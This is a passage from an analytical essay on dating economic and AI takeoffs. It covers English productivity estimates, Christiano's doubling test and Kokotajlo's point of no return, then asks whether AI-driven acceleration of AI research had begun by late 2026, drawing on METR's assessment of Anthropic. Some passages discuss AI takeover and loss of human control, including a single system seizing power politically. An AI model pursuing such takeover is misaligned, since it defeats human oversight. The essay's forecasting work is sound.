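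Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, so productivity had hardly changed in over three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between population and wages would predict, which suggests that productivity had started to grow.

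Bouscasse and colleagues let the growth rate of productivity shift twice. They fix one shift in 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimate when the other happened, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date is 1600, and the next two decades are also fairly likely. They put the chance that this shift came before 1640 at 60%, and before 1680 at 73%, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that growth began in 1680 or later. The most likely date is also 1600 in more complex versions of the model.

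The method would also make a gradual acceleration look like a sudden break, because growth in the model can only jump from one average rate to another. Kremer's population figures imply that productivity grew by about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is within the margin of error around the estimate of zero. The English evidence therefore doesn't rule out very slow growth in the Middle Ages.

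The size of the second break depends heavily on what the model includes. The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions.

| Version of the model | Before the first break | From about 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and with land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

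In the first version, the Industrial Revolution is by far the larger of the two breaks. In the third, it is much smaller, because the model no longer counts the shift from fields and forests to coal as productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that either treatment is reasonable, depending on how detailed a model one wants.

Rostow dated the start of Britain's take-off to 1783, almost two centuries later, but the two accounts are compatible because he was looking for rapid, self-sustaining growth. At 2% a decade, productivity would have risen by less than half between 1600 and 1783, which is too slow to be a take-off in his sense.

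The earlier date is more useful for testing explanations. One well-known theory is that English growth came from the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the power of the Crown and made property more secure. But in the simplest model, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew 4.2% a decade in the forty years before 1680 and 4.5% a decade afterwards, so it didn't accelerate sharply around the revolution. The new institutions therefore probably didn't start the growth, though they may have helped to sustain it.

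### Whether a slower doubling came first

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes his definition. The test doesn't depend on any particular growth rate or start date. The same rule applies at other scales, so in a slow takeoff an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

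On a pure hyperbolic curve, the result depends only on B. Each doubling multiplies the time left by 2^(−B), so it also takes 2^(−B) times as long as the doubling before it. When the first one-year doubling begins, the doubling that has just finished must have taken

2^B years

This was the fastest doubling so far, so if it took more than four years, no four-year doubling came first and the takeoff was fast. This happens only if B is above 2, since 2² = 4.

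| Growth exponent B | Length of the doubling before the first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | Slow |
| 1 | 2 years | Slow |
| 2 | 4 years | Slow, but only just |
| 3 | 8 years | Fast |

Roodman's curve is therefore a slow takeoff by a wide margin. Its first four-year doubling runs from about 2034 to 2038, and its first one-year doubling begins around 2044. "Slow" in this test means only that there are intermediate steps. The whole sequence, from the start of the four-year doubling to infinity, takes less than 13 years.

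A takeoff driven by one fast-growing sector can pass the test and still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do everything people do and its output triples every year. The table works through this example, with human output held at 100 for simplicity.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
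| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, then doubles in the fifth. If human output grew even a little, total output would fully double in the first four years, so *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats tripling as roughly the dividing line. Even so, annual growth rises from an ordinary 2.4% to 100% in four years.

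AI Impacts applied the test to past estimates of GWP and found only two likely cases of a fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, apparently without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. Both cases depend on very poor data. For the second, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a single 15,000-year stretch of slow growth, in which output rose by a third of the amount needed to double.

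The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list. The closest later case is the doubling in the three centuries after 1300. Output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, though not in the 1,200 years ending in 1300, so the acceleration technically counts as slow. On this test, farming arrived more abruptly than industry, relative to the pace of growth before each. Hanson's fits show the same contrast.

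The test is useful for comparing how abrupt accelerations are, but it doesn't date the start of the Industrial Revolution. The beginning of the first four-year doubling would be a natural start date for a future takeoff, although nobody could be sure of it until the doubling was complete.

### The point of no return

Output may be the wrong measure if the events that matter happen before it changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked on the AI Impacts comparison, prefers to date a takeoff by its "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this to be an extended period rather than a single day.

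Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from new AI capabilities, but perhaps from different ones and after different delays. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design products, build factories and replace many workers cheaply. A political takeover might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Kokotajlo concludes that the point of no return could easily come years before growth accelerates, though he accepts it could come afterwards.

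Kokotajlo offers European expansion as a precedent. In the year 1000, nobody could have said which culture, if any, would dominate the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, controlled the oceans and held forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks European dominance was largely settled by then, although the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760 and, by his reading, world output did not really speed up until about 1850.

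In the discussion that followed, one commenter objected that growth was already extraordinary by 1700, especially in Europe. The commenter compared population growth in several places:

| Period | United Kingdom, per year | Spain, per year | World, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

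Even population growth of 0.14% a year is fast if it continues for millennia. Between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, that rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000-fold, whereas standard estimates put the increase closer to 50-fold.

Kokotajlo agreed that the leading economies are a better guide than the world total. But he pointed out that growth had been as fast in some earlier centuries, so an observer before 1700 could have dismissed the rise as noise or recovery from disasters. He argued that by the time the change was clear, the outcome was already settled. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which United States output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and people recognise a new era only at the end of the second doubling. The commenter would not find this surprising, and suspected that they hardly disagreed. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported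 his case less than he had thought.

The objection is good, and the English productivity estimates strengthen it because they put the most likely start of growth a century before 1700. Kokotajlo's precedent works for world output but not very well for the leading economy, but his general argument doesn't depend on it. Another commenter cited the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo require costly reorganisation, so output can fall before it rises.

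The point of no return also depends on whose future is at stake. The Aztecs lost their empire in 1521, after a war of about two years. In 1700 the Qing and Mughal empires were still independent and contained a large share of the world's people, so it isn't obvious that European dominance was settled everywhere. This criterion is the most relevant for anyone who wants to prevent an outcome, but historians can apply it only because they know how things turned out.

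### The cause of the acceleration

Another way to date a takeoff is by its cause. The start is then when a new feedback loop first closes, or when that loop becomes the main source of improvement, as in Bostrom's crossover. For the Industrial Revolution, one candidate is the loop between coal and machines. The figures below come from the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

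| Year | Energy used (petajoules a year) | Coal's share | Energy from all other sources (petajoules a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 65 | 11% | 58 |
| 1700 | 169 | 50% | 85 |
| 1750 | 231 | 61% | 90 |
| 1800 | 517 | 79% | 108 |
| 1850 | 1,835 | 92% | 146 |

Coal supplied half of all energy by about 1700. Burning it instead of wood made households warmer and left more land free for crops, but it didn't make the next tonne of coal easier to dig. The loop began in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen's steam engine made mining easier by burning coal to pump water out of mines. Coal was already the largest source of energy by then, so a large share is a poor sign that a loop exists.

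The loop took much longer to change the economy. In the model that allows the importance of land, α, to fall, it drops from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. As α fell, population growth put less downward pressure on wages, because fields and forests no longer limited the supply of energy so tightly. This is only weak evidence for a date after 1760, because Bouscasse and colleagues, whose data on capital start in that year, assume that α was constant before then.

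The choice of date depends on which cause one favours. If the important loop ran between schooling and technology, as in Galor and Weil's model, the takeoff began when parents first found schooling worth paying for. Bouscasse and colleagues also list printing, foreign trade, the Reformation and the rise of independent farmers as possible causes of the growth after 1600. Dating by cause is the most informative method if the underlying theory is right, but economists still disagree about which theory is right.

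For AI, people at least know which feedback loop to look for, and they can measure it directly instead of waiting for output to change. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model in which the takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and ends when it can do all of them. Davidson predicts that this will take about three years. Somebody still has to choose the 20% threshold, but it applies to the cause of the acceleration, so it could give earlier notice than a threshold for growth.

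### Onset, recognition and hindsight

A takeoff can begin long before anyone can tell that it has. Its onset is a fact about the process itself, but when people recognize it depends on the records and methods they have at the time. Researchers may later settle on a date that differs from both.

Suppose an English official in the seventeenth century had the same records of wages and population that economists have now. In the simplest model, random events typically shifted productivity permanently by about 3% a decade and temporarily by another 5%. If productivity grew by 4% a decade, the total gain would take roughly half a century to reach twice the size of the usual fluctuations. At 2% a decade, it would take more than a century. So if growth began in 1600, the official could have become confident of it in about 1650 at the earliest, and quite possibly not until after 1700.

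Even then, the official couldn't have known that growth would last. Ancient Rome, Song China and the Islamic world had long periods of prosperity that eventually faded. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3% a decade would in time double wages even in a pre-industrial economy. If growth then stopped, wages would take centuries to fall back. The first century of English growth would have looked much like one of these golden ages, because what made it different happened later.

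Even with decades of later data, estimates of when growth began can change. Economists traditionally put the start at around 1800. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised their estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution downwards, which implied that more of the growth had happened earlier. Gregory Clark's productivity series, the fullest before the new one, shows England as no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Its 2010 version also contained an error that created a false drop of more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550.

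The newer estimates of productivity growth also halved between the first version of the paper and the last, though every version has growth beginning in 1600. The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. An undated draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gives 3% a decade until 1760 and 6% from 1770. In the journal version, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) give 2% a decade after 1600.

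The table gives the date that each criterion implies for the Industrial Revolution.

| Criterion | Date | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by 1% a year | About 1865 on Roodman's curve, soon after 1800 on Hanson's sum | Judging when growth became fast enough to notice within a lifetime |
| Growth becomes self-sustaining | 1783 to about 1802 in Britain, on Rostow's account | Separating the main rise from its preparation |
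| Productivity growth changes | Most likely about 1600 in England | Ruling out causes that came too late |
| A slower doubling comes first | No start date, but a slow takeoff | Comparing how abrupt different accelerations were |
| Point of no return | By 1700 on Kokotajlo's account, but 1521 for the Aztecs | Deciding how early people would have to act |
| The new loop closes | 1712, if the loop is coal and steam | Explaining the acceleration and judging whether it can continue |
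| A well-informed observer could recognise it | About 1650 at the earliest | Estimating how much warning people would get |

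## Has a fast takeoff in AI begun?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, so he seems to have meant that the process had begun and nobody could undo it. He argued that recent AI systems were smarter than people in many ways, that they greatly amplified their users' work, and that the least likely part of the job was over. These are reasons to expect a takeoff, but they don't show that one had started, because a system can make its users more productive without speeding up AI research. People argued about the claim on social media, though an article in Fortune (2025) suggested he might be right.

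Similar claims became common in 2026. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained in *Import AI 455* why he believed a takeoff towards fully automated AI research was happening. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry". He also urged AI companies to slow down, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* recounts. A personal blog post, therandomarchivist's *2027*, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that his company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

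Yet in June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had said that AI had not reached recursive self-improvement, by which it meant AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without people driving each step. The two statements are compatible if Amodei was using the term more loosely, for AI that speeds up work people still direct.

The most prominent denial that an explosion has begun is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They thought AI had not raised research productivity enough to trigger one by September, but that newer systems were probably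 getting close. Clark could sign this without contradicting himself because in May he was describing a takeoff towards full automation, and the explosion might come afterwards.

The denial is weaker than the list of names suggests. The only evidence they cite for it is the loosely calibrated estimate by Cunningham and his colleagues. They also admit that an explosion is hard to define precisely enough to measure.

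### Output and revenue

Official figures for output show no takeoff. The United States economy grew by 2.8% in 2024 and the world economy by a little over 3%, both ordinary rates. Nobody has full-year figures for 2026 yet, but even 6% growth would exceed the rates of the 1960s and be easy to notice.

The revenue of AI companies has risen much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized pace of eightfold early in 2026. Anthropic's rising share of the total could make this growth look superexponential even if each company grew at a steady rate, since Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

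The total can therefore accelerate even if neither company does, as in Hanson's sum of exponentials. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

A sector growing this fast could change world output with little warning. If it started at 0.1% of the world economy and grew 4.7-fold a year, it would add about 0.4 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 8 in the third. These figures are upper bounds, because some of the revenue would replace other spending, and sectors like this almost always slow down.

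### Capability tests

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, at about 15 points a year. Its later figures, which run to September 2026, give 14 points a year. These figures show a single break in the spring of 2024, but not growth that keeps accelerating.

METR's task horizons also began rising faster in about 2024. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons grew about 3.3-fold a year before then and about tenfold a year since. The post predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company cannot multiply a budget many times over once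 that budget accounts for much of its total spending.

This measure became much less useful in 2026. METR warned in May that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model it had tested was already at that limit. METR therefore couldn't use these tasks to detect whether horizons had begun to double every month.

### The share of research done by AI

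Anthropic publishes the clearest figures on the share of AI research that AI does. Chan and colleagues report that, by the company's figures, AI systems wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside checks.

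Even if the ratings are accurate, having AI do a larger share of the work might not speed up progress much. A post by Kwa, a METR researcher, and the comments below it apply the bottleneck argument to code. If coding takes up half of researchers' time, reducing that time to zero would at most double the pace of progress. One commenter says that people can now test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

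In late September, Naam (2026) used the companies' own figures to argue the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though these take them hours or days.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff.

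They found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their conclusion that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

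METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimates. In September, the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card estimated at least 1.5 times the earlier pace. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

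So the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 partly reflects better data, which also helps to explain the disagreement with sceptics. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos model.

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. The METR researchers' best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but they call this figure very uncertain. The tests may exaggerate progress because they cover tasks whose results are easy to check, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

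Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence would help other companies go faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in how people saw its progress, but METR takes no payment for its assessments.

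In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much higher figure than METR's. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they are compatible with its own estimate. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work overall would go about 1.85 times as fast.

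### Different answers from the same evidence

METR's figures can also be used to estimate roughly whether AI has reached Bostrom's crossover, the point after which a system's own work drives most of its improvement. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. That is 38% of the new pace, so Anthropic's models had not reached the crossover. With a pace of 2.8, the top of the confidence interval, AI's share would be 51%, just past the crossover. Both shares are probably a little low, because AI was already helping with research before October 2025.

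Anthropic has its own threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August the company said its models hadn't reached it. METR's researchers think this was less clear, and their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

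The answer may depend on whether all of the acceleration counts or only the part caused by AI. On METR's central figures, the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, close to a doubling, but AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.7 times.

The table shows the latest reading on each criterion and what would mark a start.

| Criterion | Latest reading | Has it begun? | What would mark a start |
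|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | A little over 3% in 2024 | No | Several years above 6%, or the first four-year doubling, which needs 19% a year |
| Epoch's index | About 15 points a year since 2024 | One break, in 2024 | 30 points a year, followed by a further rise |
| METR's task horizons | About tenfold growth a year, up to the 16-hour limit | One break, around 2024 | Doubling times that keep shrinking on a test with longer tasks |
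| Bostrom's crossover | AI contributes perhaps 38% of the pace at Anthropic | Probably not | A share clearly above half |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace | One break, in October 2025 | A further rise, to perhaps four times the earlier pace |
| A loop that sustains its own acceleration | Not yet, according to Chan and colleagues | Probably not | Progress that keeps speeding up with computing power and human staff held fixed |
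| Point of no return | Unknown | Unknown | No measurement that anyone could rely on in time |

A jump in the pace of progress is evidence of a takeoff in the weak sense that progress has sped up. If the new pace holds steady, growth is exponential again at a higher rate, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising.

Shorter rounds of improvement would be another sign, because the singularities in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* depend on them. A round is the time it takes a new model to help produce a better one. Chan and colleagues report that a single large training run can take three months or more. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, but companies can train several models at once, so these dates don't show that a round takes about a month.

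Outsiders need measures that companies can publish without revealing their methods. One option is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November how its models' perplexity had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. These disclosures would give the public a continuous record of the pace of progress, but better prediction may not bring a matching improvement in research.

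Spectacular results are a poor substitute for such records. In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) supports the claim in his title with results from a single week in November. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that week, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory. Even if the proofs hold up, they show only what the models can do in mathematics. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

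Many forecasters revised their expectations after METR's report, but they still put the intelligence explosion in the future. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, had written in its previous update that its timelines "haven't changed much", but it titled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, long known for expecting a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

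### Whether slow growth in output is reassuring

Slow growth in world output shows that AI hasn't yet replaced most workers or transformed manufacturing, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other research sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years, partly because higher output funds more research. The simulation is simple, but it shows that an economy can be close to explosive growth while people still do nearly all research outside software.

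Conversely, output could show no unusual growth for years after an intelligence explosion inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Watching output could therefore be reasonable for someone worried about jobs, but not enough for someone worried about losing control of AI, who would need to watch the companies.

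### How much warning is left

A start date matters most to people who plan to act when the takeoff begins. Anthropic plans to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its AI development more closely by the time it reaches its threshold. If Cotra is right that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, any unfinished measures are late.

The lag in METR's findings is also worrying. The faster pace began around October 2025, and METR's report came out 13 months later, in November 2026. Chan and colleagues use a model that starts when AI has taken over all AI research. In that model, the pace of progress is about three times the starting pace after 13 months and ten times after about 17, so a similar lag would leave roughly four months before the tenfold pace. The model ignores bottlenecks and uses central estimates. In two of the three research fields behind those estimates, the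 plausible range includes values at which progress would fade instead.

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance because laws and institutions can take years to build and the chance to act may disappear once an explosion begins. Amodei makes a similar point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Waiting for proof that the takeoff has begun therefore makes sense only if governments can respond faster than the takeoff unfolds.

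Companies' records therefore matter in practice in a way that historical data on growth don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in May to publish more detail about how AI tools were speeding up its work. The company's redactions in November withheld much of that detail, though McCandlish said its own analysis would follow within weeks.

### What "it began long ago" predicts

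Two people could agree on every reading in the table and still disagree about whether the explosion began centuries ago. Karpathy could accept METR's findings and describe them as the latest stretch of an old process of automation, while someone who reserves the word "explosion" for machines that do the research could agree with him on the findings and say it is still to come. Neither label alone is enough to predict how fast AI will improve next year.

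The claim that the takeoff began long ago gives distinct predictions only when combined with a growth curve. Roodman's curve already predicts far faster growth than the world economy has. A looser version, without his exponent, still implies that growth should rise in steps, reaching 5% and then 10% a year well before output doubles in a single year. If machines doing research is instead something new, growth could pass through those steps but wouldn't have to. A jump from 3% to 100% annual growth within a year or two would count heavily against the single curve, while a gradual rise would fit both views.

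An early date can also make the future look safer than it is. People adapted to the steam engine over several generations, and calling AI part of the same explosion suggests that they can adapt again. But they had generations to adapt because the economy took decades to double. If AI compresses years of progress into months, people will have much less time, no matter when the explosion began.
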